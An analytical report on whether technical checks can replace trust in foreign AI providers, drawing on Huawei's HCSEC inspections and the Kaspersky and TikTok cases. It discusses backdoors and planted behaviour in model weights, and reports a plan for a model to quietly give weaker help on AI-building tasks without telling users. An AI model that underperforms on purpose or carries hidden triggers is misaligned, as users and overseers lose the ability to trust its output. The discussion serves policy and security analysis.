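# Can technical assurance replace trust in a foreign AI model provider?

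## What would a user of a foreign AI model need to verify?

Most countries use artificial intelligence (AI) models built by foreign companies. These models respond to requests in ordinary language with text, computer code or images. Nearly all the organisations that train the most capable models are American or Chinese. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls these two countries "producer states" and all others "dependent states", and puts the producers' share of the computing power behind leading systems at about 90 per cent.

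Users in dependent states have reason to worry that the provider might collect what they type, or might have trained the model to behave in ways it has not disclosed. The provider here is the organisation that trained the model, whether or not it also runs the model for them. Technical assurance is the attempt to settle such worries with evidence that does not depend on trusting the provider.

Few governments can avoid relying on foreign AI models by building their own. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* describes governments from Europe to Latin America spending heavily to depend less on a few foreign providers, but calls full self-sufficiency practically impossible. Many governments are trying to keep both the US and China as suppliers. *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan's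 AI minister visited Washington in June 2026 to join an American-led group on AI supply chains, then flew to Shanghai three weeks later to join China's rival organisation as a founding member.

Suppose the health ministry of a country that builds no leading models wants one to summarise patient records, answer questions from clinics and help its programmers maintain hospital software. It is choosing between Claude Fable, from the American company Anthropic, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The ministry has no particular dispute with the American or Chinese government, and no influence over either.

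### What a model is made of

A language model consists of a fixed set of arithmetic operations and a very long list of numbers, called weights. Software turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

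These numbers, the model's weights, start out random, and training software adjusts them automatically. The software gives the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error. It adjusts all the weights accordingly and repeats the process over trillions of words. In later rounds, the provider uses sample answers and scores for good and bad replies to teach the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and take particular positions on disputed subjects.

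Whoever controls the training text or the scores can therefore shape the model's behaviour, and nothing in the model file marks what they changed. In an ordinary program, a rule such as "if the user mentions this hospital, give a wrong dose" would be in identifiable lines of code, but in a model it would be spread across many weights that also affect other behaviour.

Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells code-security tools, compares AI models with ordinary software. A patient analyst can work out everything a program does from its machine instructions, without the source code. Researchers cannot do the same with a model's weights. They can link some of the model's internal activity to recognisable concepts, but they cannot derive a complete account of how it will behave. Semgrep also points out that there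 is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. That is mildly reassuring, but less so than it would be for ordinary software, because the tools for finding such evidence in models are so weak.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone with enough computing power can download and use as they like (Webster, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Usually, however, only the weights of such models are open. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on building fully open models, notes that developers who publish weights do not necessarily disclose the training text, how they processed it, or what they did in later rounds of training. Claude Fable is closed. Anthropic does not release its weights and, according to *Behold Mythos!*, has not disclosed its size, design, training data or training methods. The ministry can therefore examine the weights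 of the Chinese model but not those of the American one, and it cannot trace the origins of either model.

### Five claims inside the word "trust"

Asking whether the ministry trusts Anthropic or Moonshot runs together several claims, any of which could be true while the others are false:

1. The provider does not keep or pass on what users enter.
2. The model that answers is the one the provider promised.
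3. The model contains no planted behaviour, meaning behaviour that someone deliberately put into it and did not disclose.
4. Later updates will not change any of this.
5. Nobody will cut off the supply.

Claim 1 can fail even when the provider acts in good faith. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company requires customer data from that model to be kept for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model past its safeguards). The policy is public and the reason for it is respectable, but the patient records would still be on foreign computers for a month.

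A more serious case involves both claims 1 and 2. In September 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of forwarding its customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives Anthropic's figures: almost 300,000 requests in ten days, through 5,380 accounts that Anthropic considers fraudulent. One customer, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, had entered several firms' internal code along with access credentials that still worked. Anthropic made a similar accusation against DeepSeek, another Chinese provider. Anthropic competes with both companies, and said it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers about the forwarding. Moonshot declined to comment. If Anthropic's account is right, a ministry that chose Kimi's online service to keep its records out of American hands could still have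 sent some of them to an American company.

Providers also substitute models openly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when Fable 5's safeguards block a request, another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice. Anthropic had at first planned for Fable to give less effective help with building advanced language models, without telling the user. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, describes the outcry over this plan, which appeared in the model's technical documentation. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. The original restriction was not quite planted behaviour, because the documentation mentioned it, but a customer who had read only the replies could not have told the difference.

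Chinese models raise the same difficulty about where claim 3 begins. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article arguing for American restrictions, reports that locally run Chinese models still deny the Tiananmen Square massacre and present Beijing's territorial claims as settled fact. It also cites a finding more directly relevant to hospital software. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Somebody may have planted that tendency, or it may equally be an accident of training the model to avoid those subjects, and we cannot tell which from the measurement alone. The ministry has to care about both, because an attacker can exploit a flaw whether or not anyone intended it. The most serious form of planted behaviour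 is a backdoor, which appears only when a particular trigger is present and may never show up in ordinary use.

On claim 4, a hosted model can change while its name stays the same. After the dispute with the American government in June 2026, Anthropic added a new filter to Fable 5 and said the filter would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. If the ministry's programmers had tested Fable 5 in the second week of June and the ministry had signed a contract in July, it would have bought a somewhat different service from the one they tested.

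That dispute is also the clearest case for claim 5. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary kept the option of reimposing the restrictions and that some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch".

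China's draft rules would restrict the transfer of models abroad, whereas the American order stopped people from using a model over the internet. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the rules, which China's commerce ministry proposed on 16 October, cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology. They exempt foreigners' access through websites, apps and application programming interfaces (APIs, the channels through which one program sends requests to another), as well as technology that is already public through open release. Days later, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), an account affiliated with Chinese state media announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. Under the draft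 rules, the ministry using Kimi could keep the weights it had already downloaded but might never receive the next version.

### Who runs the model

How much each claim matters depends on whose computers run the model. In the provider-hosted arrangement, the ministry sends its requests over the internet to machines that Anthropic or Moonshot controls. The ministry needs no special hardware and sees only the responses.

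A third party, typically a cloud company, may run the model instead. The user then relies on another organisation, possibly under another government, and may still depend on the provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Fable 5 through their clouds, and the June order interrupted access there too. Kimi K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before commercial use. Just Security observes that customers might never see the terms of that agreement. A familiar company may also host a model that nobody has checked. Microsoft's documentation states that models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves the evaluation to the customer.

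In the self-hosted arrangement, the ministry downloads the weights and runs them on computers it controls. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, all of which must fit in the computers' fast memory for the model to answer at a useful speed. Anthropic does not release Fable's weights, so the ministry can self-host only the Chinese candidate. American models can be open-weight too. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) records that OpenAI released two such models in August 2025.

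| Claim | Provider-hosted | Hosted by a third party | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No keeping or passing on of data | Does the provider store or forward requests? | Does the host do so, and does anything reach the provider? | Does any software around the model send data out? |
| 2. The promised model | Which model answers each request? | Does the host run the model it names, unaltered? | Do the downloaded weights match those the provider published? |
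| 3. No planted behaviour | What did the provider train into the model? | What did the provider train in, and did the host add anything? | What did the provider train in, and does it survive retraining? |
| 4. No change through updates | Can the provider alter the service without notice? | Can the host or the provider alter it? | Does each new version still have the properties of the old one? |
| 5. Continued supply | Can the provider or its government stop the service? | Can the host, the provider or either one's government stop it? | Can anyone block new versions, repairs or hardware? |

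The table includes retraining because owners of an open-weight model can try to train unwanted behaviour out of it. *Project Greenhouse* cautions that even if retraining removes the behaviours the owners test for, hidden ones may remain.

### Evidence about a product, trust in an actor

Security analysts often divide a threat into capability, opportunity and intent. Capability is the skill and means to do harm. Every provider of a large model can plant behaviour in it, because the provider runs the training. Opportunity is the access needed to use that capability. Moonshot has this access whenever a patient record reaches its servers, and has far less if the ministry runs the weights on machines with no outside connection. Intent is the wish to do harm, or the willingness to do it under orders.

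Technical checks mostly reduce the opportunity to do harm. Cutting a network connection does this, and so can remote attestation, a signed statement from hardware that shows a distant party which software it has loaded. Tests of a model's behaviour may catch traces of harm already done. No technical check measures intent, and the provider's own intentions may not be the ones that matter because of jurisdiction risk, the risk that a state lawfully compels a provider under its authority to act against users. Anthropic said publicly that it disagreed with the June order and believed the matter was a misunderstanding, but it cut off its customers the same evening. A ministry that had judged Anthropic's goodwill perfectly would still have lost the model.

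Assurance is therefore justified confidence in a stated property of a product, such as "these weights are the ones Moonshot published in July", whereas trust means relying on how an actor will use the freedom it still has. A file of weights does not change by itself, so a valid finding about it stays valid. A finding about a hosted service holds only until someone with access changes the service, after which the customer is relying on that person.

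Even when a product doesn't change, its users must place some trust in how it was built. Semgrep cites a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson about compilers, the programs that turn source code into runnable software. Thompson described one that secretly inserted a backdoor into the programs it compiled, including later versions of itself, while its own source code looked clean. Inspecting the source code was not enough, because the inspector also had to trust the tools used to build the program.

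Woodward and Rogoyski's example of satellite navigation concerns a provider's future conduct. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, an ally for several decades, paid for its own system, Galileo. European governments could measure the quality of the GPS signal whenever they liked, but they could not verify whether the United States would cut it off.

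### Two positions

One view is that a model's nationality does not matter if the checks are good enough. Just Security proposes that the American government write testing standards for jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and ideological alignment, and says any model that passed, American or foreign, "would be considered safe". Semgrep also urges buyers to worry about every model whose lineage they cannot understand, not only those from a particular country. But the view that nationality does not matter depends on being able to detect backdoors. Just Security lists their presence among the things testers can measure, while Semgrep says nobody can yet detect them reliably.

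The opposing view is that no check is enough when a hostile state has power over its companies. The US Commerce Department applied this reasoning in June 2024 when it prohibited the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Russian law could compel the company to cooperate with the intelligence services, and its software had privileged access to users' computers, so the department found the risk unacceptable however well the product performed. Just Security proposes that test results should decide, but also recommends the Kaspersky precedent as one possible model for dealing with Moonshot. These proposals are hard to reconcile, because if jurisdiction alone is enough to exclude a provider, passing the tests cannot make it acceptable.

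On the first view, the health ministry can write one list of tests, apply them to both candidates and buy whichever passes. On the second, it must first ask which government can give orders to which company. Since Anthropic is subject to American law just as Moonshot is subject to Chinese law, the ministry may find that it has no acceptable supplier.

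## What did ten years of inspecting Huawei's equipment establish?

Britain took a position between these two with Huawei, the Chinese maker of phone and broadband network equipment. The government had always considered Huawei a higher-risk supplier, but it let operators such as BT and Vodafone use the equipment while specialists at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) looked for weaknesses in it. The centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Its published results are the fullest record of a government inspecting technology from a company it did not trust.

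### How the centre worked

Huawei owned HCSEC and agreed its budget. However, the centre's staff had to pass Developed Vetting, the clearance Britain requires of its own intelligence officers, and they took technical direction from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Because the centre was inside the company, Huawei could give it source code without handing the code to an outsider. From 2014 an Oversight Board reviewed the arrangement. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy.

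The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, which covers 2019, describes the inspection procedure. The centre, the NCSC and the operators drew up a yearly programme of products to examine, ranked by risk, and an NCSC technical director approved it. The NCSC wanted every relevant product evaluated at least once every two years. The products were so large and complex that the analysts depended on tools to scan them in full. They also tested equipment on replicas of the operators' networks, since a product that is safe alone may be unsafe when combined with others.

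When analysts found a flaw, they estimated its impact and reported it at the same time to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters, which had to repair it. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, Huawei might get the full details later than the others, as happened in 2019, so that British operators could protect themselves first.

Every year the accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited whether HCSEC could act independently of Huawei's headquarters in matters such as hiring, purchasing and reporting, but not the quality of its technical work. For 2019 the auditors found only small lapses. Huawei had been late with five of 30 requests for hardware and three of 27 for software, and three reports on low-impact flaws had reached Huawei before the NCSC or the operators. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) described a more awkward problem from the following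 year: "a contractual matter" had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The board did not explain further, but an inspector is in a weak position if its choice of products depends on a contract with the supplier.

### Binary equivalence

The analysts read source code, but a base station (the equipment at a phone mast) runs a binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from that code. If the two do not correspond, the analysts have studied a different product from the one in the network. Binary equivalence is proof that they do correspond, and establishing it takes several steps:

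1. The company hands over the complete source code for one version of the product, along with the build environment, meaning the compilers, settings and scripts that it used to produce the binary.
2. The inspectors use these to build the product themselves.
3. They compare their binary with the one the company delivers to operators, and account for every difference. Some differences are harmless, such as the time of compilation recorded in the file.
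4. Someone checks that the equipment in the network is running the binary that passed the comparison.

HCSEC first tried this in 2011 but failed at the first step. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the source code for features that British operators had bought, which was not enough to build a whole product. In December 2016 Huawei promised complete code and build environments for all products, and HCSEC appears to have received full code from 2017.

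The second step was hard too. In 2016, and again in 2018, HCSEC found that Huawei kept poor control of its source code and of the computers on which it built its products. This made it hard for Huawei to help HCSEC recreate the conditions in which a release had been built. The 2018 review recorded a match for one product. By the end of 2019 HCSEC had verified equivalence for eight product builds, but according to the HCSEC Oversight Board each match came from a special project for Britain, not from Huawei's ordinary release process. The NCSC therefore doubted that the matches would continue.

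For at least its first six years, then, HCSEC examined code without proof that British networks ran it. Analysts could still confirm a flaw by testing the equipment itself, but a clean review of the source code would have been little evidence that the binary was safe. Even a perfect match between the company's build and the inspectors' build would not rule out a backdoor, because a dishonest compiler of the kind Ken Thompson described would insert the same one into both.

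Having several versions of the same product added to HCSEC's work. In 2019, Britain's four mobile operators were running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station. Huawei said all five belonged to one global product line, but its patches changed so much of the product that HCSEC had to analyse the code separately for each operator. The NCSC had wanted a single version that was widely used abroad, so that Britain could benefit from other countries' analysis, but it saw no evidence that the British versions were sold elsewhere. Each large patch also made earlier findings less useful.

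### What the inspectors found

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) covers 2018 and, with the two later reports, allows a comparison over three years. Evaluations fell in 2020 because the pandemic kept staff out of the secure building for much of the year.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at the end of the year | 38 | 39 | 39 |
| Evaluations of single products | 39 | 42 | 24 |
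| Evaluations of operators' deployments | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Binary equivalence | 1 product | 8 builds | 8 builds |
| The board on Huawei's progress | "No material progress" | "Limited progress" | "No overall improvement" in quality |

Many of the flaws were elementary. Analysts found default passwords, weak cryptography and programs that an attacker could crash or take over by sending them badly formed data. In 2019 they discovered critical vulnerabilities in the equipment that connects homes and offices to the fixed network, and operators had to take what the HCSEC Oversight Board called "extraordinary action". Huawei issued a patch on time, but it included a new command that switched off some of the product's defences. The NCSC saw this as a sign of a complete lack of security awareness.

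Other problems were slow to fix even after everyone agreed on them. A very large number of circuit boards in British networks ran an old operating system that its maker was about to stop supporting. Work on replacing it began 18 months after the NCSC identified the problem, and by December 2019 Huawei and the operators had dealt with 17 per cent of the boards. Huawei had meanwhile announced plans to spend $2 billion over five years reforming its software engineering, but the NCSC said it had seen no credible plan for the money.

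The board concluded that it could offer "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks from Huawei in the long term. Even that assurance depended on the inspections. HCSEC's work had made the defects fairly well understood in Britain, so in an emergency the NCSC could tell Huawei what to repair in the equipment already there.

The NCSC did not believe that interference by the Chinese state had caused the defects. It blamed poor engineering. It thought a range of attackers could exploit the flaws, but knew of no case in which anyone had done so in Britain. The amount of bad code supports that judgement, since a saboteur needs only one or two flaws. But the judgement covers only the flaws that HCSEC found, and code is poor evidence of motive. A programmer who wants a hidden way in can leave out a check on the length of a message, and the omission looks like carelessness. The inspectors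 had also found code in which Huawei's developers had redefined safe functions as unsafe ones, so that a line which appeared to follow the rules broke them. The NCSC thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of correcting it. That is very different from espionage, but a spy could use the same method.

### Why Britain removed the equipment

Britain never relied on inspection alone. In January 2020 the NCSC (2020) published advice on "high risk vendors". It classed Huawei as one partly because Chinese law could oblige the company to act against Britain and partly because its engineering was poor. The NCSC advised operators to keep such vendors out of the core of their networks, where the most sensitive functions sit, and to limit them to 35 per cent of the access network, which connects customers to the core. It also told them to use a high-risk vendor only if the NCSC had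 designed a plan for managing the risk. Huawei was the only company with such a plan, and HCSEC was an essential part of it.

Six months later the government reversed its position because of a change in American law. The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts access to American technology, in May 2019. The damage was limited at first because Huawei had stockpiled components and could replace many others with chips it designed itself. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's supply of chips it had designed, wherever they were made, if the manufacturing process relied on controlled American technology.

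According to the NCSC's analysis, one way the new rule undermined future checks was that it could stop Huawei from sending HCSEC the affected equipment, designs and binaries, because HCSEC was legally part of Huawei's British company. The NCSC and Huawei solved this in November 2020 by moving the centre into a new company that was not on the Entity List.

They could not solve the other problem by reorganising. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' processors, or recreate the tools and factories for making advanced chips without American technology, which would normally take decades. Inspectors would then have to assess products built in a hurry with tools that nobody outside Huawei or its partners had seen. The NCSC expected that gaining confidence in these products would be "extremely challenging" and might be impossible. If Huawei found a way round the rule,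 the US government would probably change it again.

On 14 July 2020 ministers announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Fortune (2020) reported that GCHQ had repeatedly called the equipment safe enough to use, and changed its advice that week. The ministers' decision seems to go further than the published technical advice. The NCSC advised operators not to use 5G equipment redesigned because of the sanctions, but its plan still covered equipment they had already installed. It also considered removing Huawei from all fixed and mobile networks, and concluded that the disruption would be a far greater risk than keeping the equipment. It was willing to let operators keep buying Huawei's fibre broadband equipment for a time, because Nokia was the only other established supplier.

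*The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the defence think tank RUSI, attributes the revised advice to Huawei's changed circumstances under the sanctions. China's intelligence law and its record of cyber attacks were as well known in January as in July, but by July a third country's sanctions had reduced Britain's ability to keep checking Huawei's equipment.

Removal has been slow. BT told a House of Commons committee in 2020 that Huawei supplied about two-thirds of its 4G radio network, and Vodafone put the figure for its own at roughly a third. In 2022 the government made the 2027 removal deadline legally binding on 35 operators (UK government, *Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022). BT missed the December 2023 deadline for removing Huawei equipment from its network core (ISPreview, *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network*, 2024). By March 2026, according to its technology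 chief, Huawei equipment was gone from BT's 5G radio network and largely gone from 4G. The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026) puts the cost at hundreds of millions of pounds. The work has taken longer than expected across the industry, and Tarre's *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (2026) reports an analyst's view that it has held back 5G in London.

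Outsiders cannot easily check the operators' progress. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, sends its progress reports to the responsible minister, and when asked for a list of breaches, it replied that it held none (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). A minister also decided to stop publishing the Oversight Board's reports on the inspections after 2021, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* adds that work at Banbury continued, but that it was unclear whether anyone was still writing the reports.

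### Success or failure?

The NCSC thought the inspections had succeeded, and described the discovery of so many flaws as "an indication of the model working properly". A good deal of evidence supports this view. Operators learned of critical vulnerabilities before anyone was known to have used them. In 2020 Huawei fixed everything HCSEC reported, and by the end of that year only a quarter of the boards with the outdated operating system still needed attention. British networks were safer than they would have been using the same equipment without inspections.

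Others saw a decade of inspections that never produced a clean result. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a law firm's briefing, says the board's findings strengthened the US government's case against the company, even though the board had not blamed the Chinese state. On that view, Huawei gave its critics their best evidence by opening its code, and rivals that kept theirs closed avoided similar embarrassment. *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense*, an article on a telecoms news site, finds the NCSC's reasoning plausible but says it seems to imply that the earlier policy had "flimsy foundations".

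The complaint about clean results seems to me too demanding, because no review of millions of lines of code can prove that nothing is wrong with them, whoever wrote them. The lack of a comparison with other suppliers is a better objection. RUSI suggests that Britain may have scrutinised Huawei's technology more closely than any other provider's. The board measured Huawei against good industry practice, and its published reports do not show how Ericsson's or Nokia's code would have done under the same inspection. The reports establish that Huawei's engineering was bad, but not that its replacements are better.

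The criticism that Britain's plan had flimsy foundations is partly fair. The plan depended on a Chinese company steadily supplying equipment and design information in forms that British inspectors already understood, and the United States was able to interrupt that supply. A government that relies on inspecting a foreign product should consider who could stop the inspections, as well as what inspectors might find.

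### Would AI reviewers have solved the problem?

The Oversight Board was not concerned about the size of HCSEC's staff, even though it fell to 34 at one point in 2019. But suitable recruits were scarce, because the centre needed specialists who could also pass the vetting. In 2018 it rejected a significant number of candidates because of the vetting requirement, and one recruit failed the vetting after starting work. The NCSC did not think the centre could grow fast enough to examine Huawei's redesigned products.

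AI models would make the number of inspectors matter much less. In 2026 they can search large programs for flaws far faster than forty people can, so inspecting five versions of a base station would mean running the same review five times. They could recheck each patch on the day it arrived. They can also help analysts analyse binaries directly. Binary equivalence would then be less important, because the binary is what the equipment runs.

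Finding flaws was only one of the bottlenecks, though. Huawei still had to repair them, and engineers had to visit equipment all over the country to replace boards. A faster reviewer would have found more flaws to fix. It also could not have examined designs that American law prevented Huawei from sending, or determined from a missing length check whether the programmer was careless or dishonest.

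The inspectors would also need a model they could trust. Huawei's headquarters had to approve the Banbury building before it could hold the company's source code, and probably wouldn't let anyone send that code to Anthropic's servers. Running Kimi K3 inside the building would keep the code there, but British inspectors would then rely on a Chinese model to find faults in Chinese equipment. They could reduce that risk by giving the same code to several open-weight models from different countries and checking where the results differed.

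The health ministry would have less to inspect than HCSEC did. HCSEC could inspect the source code of Huawei's products, although the code was bad. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be to repeat its training and compare the resulting weights with those supplied. A reviewer could examine the ordinary software that loads and runs Kimi K3, much as HCSEC examined base stations, but any planted behaviour would be in the weights.

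## Why did the United States reject the checks that Kaspersky and TikTok offered?

Britain inspected Huawei's equipment for almost ten years before ordering its removal. The United States rejected comparable offers from Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, and TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance. Both had offered to let outsiders examine their code and to keep most of their American customers' data in the United States. American officials concluded that these measures could not make a company safe if it had to obey a hostile government.

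### Kaspersky's offer

In August 2021 the Justice Department asked the Commerce Department to review Kaspersky's American business. A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department prohibit technology from companies under the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as Russia, if the risk is "undue or unacceptable". After almost three years of subpoenas, meetings and written arguments, the *Final Determination* (2024) by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security barred Kaspersky from selling antivirus and cybersecurity software to new American customers starting 20 July 2024, and from updating existing copies starting 29 September. It gave three grounds.

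One reason was Russia's jurisdiction over Kaspersky. The company developed much of its software in Russia, where its founder and majority owner lived. Russian law required the company to help the security service, the FSB, on request, and Kaspersky did not dispute this.

The department was also concerned about access to data. Antivirus software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can read everything on the machine. Kaspersky's software could also send suspicious files back to the company for analysis. Kaspersky decided what counted as suspicious and could change the criteria daily, so the department feared that someone could use the criteria to search customers' computers for sensitive information.

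The remaining ground was sabotage. Kaspersky, or Russian officials acting through it, could install malicious software on customers' machines. During an attack, they could also withhold the continual signature updates that chosen customers' antivirus software needs to recognise new threats.

Kaspersky proposed changes to its American staffing and operations, along with several technical measures. Under the technical measures, Kaspersky would process American customers' data in the United States, and an independent reviewer would check both the data going to Kaspersky and the updates coming back, according to the company's account in TechRadar's *Kaspersky offered third-party review of code before ban from US markets*.

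The department replied that new staffing in America would not stop employees in Russia from reaching the systems. Kaspersky said those employees saw only statistics and data that nobody could link to a person. The department answered that this limit was an internal policy, which managers could change at will and engineers could get round by writing vulnerabilities into the code. It added that Kaspersky would not need to plant malware, since it could tell Russian hackers which customers ran which vulnerable programs.

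An independent reviewer who examined every update before release could spot a malicious one. A reviewer who compared the signatures sent to different customers would also notice if one group stopped receiving them, though perhaps only after an attack had begun. But the reviewer would have no way of noticing a threat that Kaspersky had discovered and kept secret.

The public cannot tell how well the department weighed such possibilities. Its detailed answers to Kaspersky are in an appendix, which the department keeps confidential because it contains the company's business information. Kaspersky complained that its proposal "was simply ignored", which is hard to reconcile with the department's request for more details in January 2024.

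The department also based its decision on whether Russia could use the software to harm the United States, not on how well the software protected its users. No laboratory test of the product could therefore have changed the result. The ban did not cover Kaspersky's threat reports, training and consulting where these were purely informational, which shows that the department was objecting to the combination of Russian jurisdiction and access to customers' computers.

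### What TikTok offered

TikTok has about 170 million users in the United States. Officials feared that China would use the app to collect data about them, and that it would secretly influence which videos they saw. President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the American business in August 2020, but the government held off enforcing the order while the two sides negotiated. In August 2022 TikTok submitted what it called a final draft of a National Security Agreement. The plan, which TikTok developed with the American cloud company Oracle, became known as Project Texas. It had four main parts:

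- **A separate American unit.** TikTok US Data Security would run the service in the United States. The government would approve its key managers and its three directors, none of whom could have ties to ByteDance. ByteDance would still own it.
- **Oracle hosting.** Oracle would store Americans' personal data in the United States. ByteDance could receive only certain exceptions, such as scrambled usernames for directing traffic and data needed in emergencies.
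- **Source-code review.** ByteDance would continue to write the code, but Oracle would inspect it and a second inspector would check the process. Only Oracle and the American unit could put the code into use.
- **A shutdown power.** The government could tell Oracle to suspend the app after certain violations. TikTok called this a "kill switch".

The plan would have given Oracle more control than HCSEC had in Britain, where for years inspectors could not prove that the code they read was the code in the network. TikTok carried out parts of the plan without waiting for a signed agreement. According to Bloomberg Government's *Oracle’s Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025), TikTok and Oracle spent several years and billions of dollars on it.

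### Why officials thought they could not monitor it

In March 2023 officials told ByteDance that the draft was not enough. They wanted it to sell TikTok's American business to a trusted buyer and move the source code and algorithm development out of China. TikTok's lawyers said that officials had begun to back away from the talks in August 2022 "for reasons that have never been explained" (Axios, 2024). David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, did give reasons in a sworn declaration filed in court in July 2024 (U.S. government, 2024).

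His best-known argument concerns the size of the code. ByteDance had told officials in 2022 that TikTok's source code had 2 billion lines, compared with about 50 million for Windows. Oracle estimated that a review would take three years even if the code stayed the same, which works out at about 1.8 million lines a day. ByteDance would also keep changing the code during the review.

TikTok's expert, Christopher Simkins, had represented the Justice Department on the government committee that reviews foreign investments. Simkins replied that the 2 billion lines covered everything on TikTok's servers as well as the app. The iPhone app had 18.6 million lines. Reviewers would scan the code automatically, compare any open-source components with the public versions, and read only selected parts themselves. After this first review, which the draft committed Oracle to finishing in 180 days, they would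 need to examine only the changes.

Simkins's argument is the more convincing one, and AI models that can search code have since strengthened it. But Newman also argued that even a complete review would not be enough. TikTok's employees can promote a video by hand, known as "heating", and viewers cannot tell when this happens. Heating has an ordinary commercial use, but the same code would work equally well for propaganda. An inspector who understood every line would learn that heating was possible, but not why someone had used it on a particular day.

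Simkins answered that the American unit would have to approve every heating campaign, and that auditors could check the records against TikTok's published policies. These checks would make crude manipulation risky but would be less useful against a campaign that fitted the policies. Newman pointed out that if videos criticising an American ally spread during a war, the feed would look the same whether they spread because they were popular, because they were newsworthy or because the Chinese government had asked for them.

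Officials had a similar worry about data. Monitors could see information leaving for ByteDance, but Newman thought they could not tell a legitimate transfer from a malicious one. Simkins said the draft allowed far less data to leave than Newman supposed, and that the government would approve the rules for each release.

For comparison, Newman described a Chinese investment in a business near a military base. The government could bar Chinese citizens from the site, have a third party guard the gate, and check the logbooks and camera footage. A violation would be obvious, whereas TikTok's permitted and forbidden activities would look alike from outside.

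Officials did not think the shutdown power would help much either. It covered a narrow list of mostly obvious violations, such as stopping Oracle from inspecting the code, and ByteDance could contest its use at several stages. The government would also have to discover a hidden threat in time to act on it.

Newman concluded that an agreement of this kind needs "a baseline level of trust", because the company's own staff carry it out day to day. Officials lacked that trust for reasons that went beyond Chinese law. Newman cited reporting by Forbes that ByteDance had dismissed four internal auditors for improperly tracking journalists through their IP addresses. People familiar with the company had told investigators that staff shared Americans' personal data over an internal messaging system with servers in China. These were not breaches of the agreement, which was not yet in force, but they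 weakened ByteDance's case for asking the government to rely on its good faith.

Newman thought that checks could not replace trust in TikTok's case. His example of the military base suggests that checks can do more where a breach is easy to recognise.

### What the courts decided

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok challenged the law and offered its draft agreement as a milder alternative. In December the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024). The judges did not doubt that the agreement would reduce the risks to some extent. They regarded the dispute over whether it would reduce them enough, including the disagreement about source-code review, as a matter "of judgment, not of fact", and they would not substitute their own judgement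 for the government's on national security.

The government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the government could act on a reasonable prediction, and noted that TikTok had never squarely denied manipulating content elsewhere at China's direction.

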